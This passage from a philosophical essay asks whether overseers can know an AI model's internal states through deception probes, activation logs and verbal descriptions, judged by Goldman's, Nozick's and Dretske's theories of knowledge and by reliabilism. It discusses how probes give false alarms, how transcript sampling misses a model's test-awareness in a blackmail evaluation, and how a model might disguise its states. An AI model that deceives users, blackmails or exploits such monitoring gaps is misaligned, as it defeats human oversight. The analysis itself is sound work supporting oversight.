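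How much developers know about a system's internal states also depends on its design. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval contrasts deep networks with linear statistical models, in which each parameter has an interpretable role because the modeller attached it to a named quantity, such as income in a simple credit model. When developers train a general-purpose deep network, they don't assign its parameters to named quantities.

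Kieval argues that designers can recover some of this if they build knowledge of a subject into the architecture. Such choices give them "defeasible warrant", meaning support that later evidence could overturn, for thinking that the network's representations follow real structure in that subject. The image classifier InceptionV1 shows what design can settle in advance. Because it applies the same weights at every place in an image, its designers could know before training that a unit would look for much the same thing on the left as on the right. They still had to study unit 4c:447 to find out that it looked for cars. (Kieval is mainly concerned with what networks tell scientists about the world, which is a further step from what networks represent.)

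### Right by accident

Robert Nozick's *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), a chapter abridged from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, gives an example of a causal connection that doesn't produce knowledge. A man floats in a tank, unaware of his surroundings, while operators stimulate his brain. They happen to give him the belief that this is happening. The belief is true, and his situation is part of its cause, but he doesn't know that he is in a tank, because the operators could just as easily have made him believe something else.

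Experiments with injected concepts suggest how an internal state could cause a model to report it correctly without the model knowing about it. Most of Qwen3-235B's wrong guesses about the injected concept were "apple". If the researchers had injected "apple", the injection could have caused the model to give the right answer. But the model might well have said "apple" whatever they had injected.

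Goldman's first theory can handle some of these cases. A reader who thinks that the model recognised the concept has misunderstood how the answer was produced, so she fails his condition on inference. *Gettiering Goldman (2011)* offers other examples of justified true beliefs that have the required causal connection but are not knowledge, and argues that attempts to rescue the theory are unsatisfactory.

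Goldman himself gave up the requirement that a belief be causally connected to the fact. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, describes Henry, who correctly identifies a barn while driving through the countryside. Unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché imitations that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry is looking at a real barn in good light, so nothing is wrong with the causal chain. Goldman still thinks we would deny that Henry knows it is a barn, because he would have believed the same about an imitation. To know something, a person must be able to distinguish the actual situation from the relevant alternatives in which the belief would be false.

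Overseers can be in Henry's position. Suppose a direction is active when a model plans to deceive its user, and equally active when it writes dialogue for a character who lies. An overseer uses a probe for this direction to monitor a service used mostly by novelists. She gets an alarm, concludes that the model is planning to deceive its user, and this time she is right. But most alarms on that service come from fiction, and she can't tell those from alarms caused by real deception. On a service that only processes invoices, the same reading from the same probe might give her knowledge. In the earlier example of alarms for a rare state, the value of an alarm also depended on where people used the probe.

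A tool can make some kinds of mistakes and still provide knowledge of a model's internal states. Goldman imagines Oscar, who sees a dachshund and correctly believes that it is a dog. Oscar would also mistake a wolf for a dog, but he still knows that the dachshund is one, because a wolf would look quite different to him. The possibility of mistaking another animal for a dog undermines his knowledge only if that animal would look the same as the dachshund to him, or very similar. Likewise, a strong reading on the Golden Gate Bridge direction might show that the model is representing the bridge, even though weak readings often accompany unrelated text. But a log that recorded only whether the direction was active wouldn't distinguish strong readings from weak ones.

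It is less clear which alternatives are relevant. Goldman asks whether it would matter if the only imitation barns were in Sweden, and leaves open whether such questions have a correct answer. He is attracted to the view that the answer depends partly on the person deciding whether to call something knowledge. If so, a regulator and a developer could agree about every test result but disagree about whether the developer knows something, because the regulator takes seriously the possibility that the model disguises its states and the developer thinks this far-fetched.

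### Information, tracking and reliability

Several theories replace the causal chain with a stricter or more general condition. Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) analyses knowledge as belief caused by information. His summary of the book, Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines the information in a signal by probability. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if and only if

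$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

where $k$ is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, there is certain to be some.

Dretske demands certainty partly because a high probability isn't enough for knowledge. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, we can't know from those odds alone that it is red. A threshold below certainty would also allow a signal to carry two pieces of information separately but not together. If the threshold were 0.95, for example, two readings of a model could each meet it even though the probability that both are correct was as low as 0.90.

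The other reason concerns copying. Information should survive if each step passes it on, but small errors add up. Suppose that a reading goes from an activation to a probe, a summary, a dashboard, a report and finally an auditor, and that each of these five steps is 98 per cent reliable. If the errors are independent and never cancel out, the probability that the auditor receives the right content is

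$$0.98^5 \approx 0.90$$

With a threshold of 0.95, every step would have passed on the information, yet the auditor wouldn't have it.

The obvious objection to requiring certainty for knowledge is that we would then know almost nothing. Dretske acknowledges this and appeals to relevant alternatives, which lets him ignore possibilities too remote to matter. This might help with a stored activation, where a copying error is a remote possibility. It doesn't help much with the selected Gemini probe, which raised false alarms on 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts.

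Nozick's theory has no threshold. In addition to a true belief, it requires that

- if the fact were not so, the person would not believe it;
- if it were so, the person would believe it.

Nozick says that a belief meeting these conditions tracks the truth. Henry fails the condition about falsehood, because he would still believe he was looking at a barn if it were an imitation. The man in the tank meets that condition but fails the one about truth, because the operators could easily have left him in the tank without that belief.

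The requirement about truth matters for tools that examine only a sample of a transcript. In the Opus 4.6 blackmail test, Anthropic's researchers described only 50 tokens of each transcript and usually missed the short passage where the model's suspicion appeared. An overseer whose sample included that passage would have a true belief, but she probably would not have formed it from a different sample.

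The conditions need a refinement, which Nozick illustrated with a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would tell her he was well, so she would still believe it. We still want to say that she knows, because she can see him. Nozick therefore considers only what a person would believe using the same method. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* gets a similar result by requiring the person's reasons to depend on the fact. A tool's reading may give a developer such a reason even if the prompt alone would have convinced her.

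Under Nozick's tracking theory, a developer can know that a model represents a test because her tool would have reported nothing if the model did not. But she may not know that the tool's report is correct, because she would still believe it was correct if it were false. Yet the report's correctness follows from what she knows about the model. Many philosophers regard this as a reason to reject the theory.

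Reliabilism is more lenient. *Knowledge Without Foundations* defines knowledge as true belief from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs in both actual and relevant hypothetical situations. Goldman later applied the same idea to justification, so that highly reliable processes produce justified beliefs (Information Philosopher's *Alvin Goldman* summarises this theory in his own words).

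Reliabilism suits imperfect instruments, but under it, whether a belief counts as knowledge depends on how we describe the process that produced it. This is known as the generality problem. The selected Gemini probe raised false alarms on 6.7 per cent of harmless short questions about security, almost ten times its rate on ordinary short prompts. An alarm on a short question about hacking comes both from applying the probe to short prompts and from applying it to questions about security. Reliabilists need a reason to prefer one description, and the general theory doesn't provide one.

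### Suppressing the state while keeping the text

A contributor to the question-and-answer site AskPhilosophers objects that we can't check whether Nozick's conditions hold. Nobody can visit the nearest possible world in which she isn't typing to see whether she still believes she is typing. Developers are better placed, because they can rerun a model on the same text with one of its internal states removed.

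Suppose that two tools translate activations into words, and a developer wants to know whether to trust their output when it indicates that a model represents a test. She collects 200 transcripts in which independent evidence shows that the model has that representation. She replays each transcript and applies both tools, then repeats this with the representation removed before the layer that the tools read. As a control, she instead removes a random part of the activation of the same size as the representation. The results below are invented.

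| Condition, with 200 transcripts | Reports of a test from tool A | Reports of a test from tool B |
|---|---|---|
| State left in place | 180 | 180 |
| Random part removed | 178 | 179 |
| State removed | 12 | 150 |

Tools A and B look equally good if the state is always present. But when the developer removes it, B still reports it in 83 per cent of the cases where it did so before, compared with 7 per cent for A. These figures assume that each tool's remaining reports are on transcripts it had already flagged. B apparently infers from traces of the text what a sensible model would suspect. Removing the state therefore tests for the confabulated readings that worry users of natural language autoencoders.

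Nozick's theory applies to each report separately. Removing the state stopped 168 of A's reports and only 30 of B's, and those reports seem to meet his requirement that a belief would not be held if it were false. Goldman's first theory can give a different answer for the rest. If the state contributed to a report that the text would have produced anyway, the state is a cause of the report even though the report doesn't depend on it. Nozick mentions such backup causes as a difference between his condition and a causal one.

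It is debatable whether the altered run shows what would have happened without the state. If the model hadn't suspected a test, the prompt might have looked less like an exam, and B might then have given no signal either. B might therefore be enough for someone who only wants to sort ordinary prompts, but an overseer who worries that a model's states may differ from what the text suggests needs to keep the text fixed.

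For Dretske and the reliabilists, the important figure is how often a report is correct. If we combine the runs with the state in place and the runs without it, the proportions are

$$A:\ \frac{180}{180+12} \approx 0.94 \qquad\qquad B:\ \frac{180}{180+150} \approx 0.55$$

A reliabilist might accept A's reports as knowledge and would reject B's, although A's figure of 94 per cent would fall if the state were rarer than in this test. Dretske would reject both, and A's figure is the same as the proportion of red balls in his bag example. The counts from a test of this size could not satisfy him on their own, because even if A had been silent in all 200 altered runs, its true rate of false reports could be as high as about 1.5 per cent.

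The test also depends on how the developer removes the state. If she tests a linear probe by removing the probe's own direction, as in amnesic probing, the probe's score stops depending on the activation, whatever the direction represents, so she has to identify the state by some other method. If she removes too little and the model keeps a second copy of the state, a tool that still reports the state may be right. And if the part she removed represented the exam format instead of a belief about being tested, the experiment shows only that A responds to the format.

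### What the theories imply for each kind of reading

| Theory | Log of activations, for the numbers | Probe, for the content | Verbal description, for the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal connection | Knowledge | Knowledge if the developer is right about what the probe responds to | Knowledge only of claims that really came from the state |
| Discrimination | Knowledge | Knowledge where nothing else likely to occur gives a similar reading | Doubtful for details, since a false version can look just as plausible |
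| Information | Knowledge if we may ignore copying errors | No knowledge at the error rates measured so far | No knowledge |
| Tracking | Knowledge | Knowledge if the reading would stop without the state and appear with it | The same test, applied to each claim |
| Reliability | Knowledge | Knowledge if readings of that kind are nearly always right | Possible for recurring themes, unlikely for names and quotations |

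On all five theories, a developer can know which numbers a model computed, but having the numbers is not enough to know what they represent. The theories disagree mostly about how much error a reading can have and still count as knowledge. Verbal descriptions are the hardest to count as knowledge because each contains several claims, only some of which may depend on the activation.

On these theories, someone can also know something without being able to show that they know it. Goldman holds that we can know Lincoln was born in 1809 even if we have forgotten where we learned it, provided that memory has preserved a belief that was once well-founded. A developer who inherits a well-founded label could likewise know what a direction represents without remembering the experiments behind it. Goldman also finds it natural to say that an automatic door "knows" someone is coming, because it reliably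 distinguishes a visitor from an empty doorway, though it would be odd to say that the door has good reasons.

Traditional theories of knowledge require reasons for trusting a reading, and in practice auditors do too. A developer's reading of a model's internal state may be reliable, but an auditor who has only the developer's word can't tell it from a confident mistake. She needs the test results and a way to repeat the tests, which for a suppression test requires access to the model's activations.
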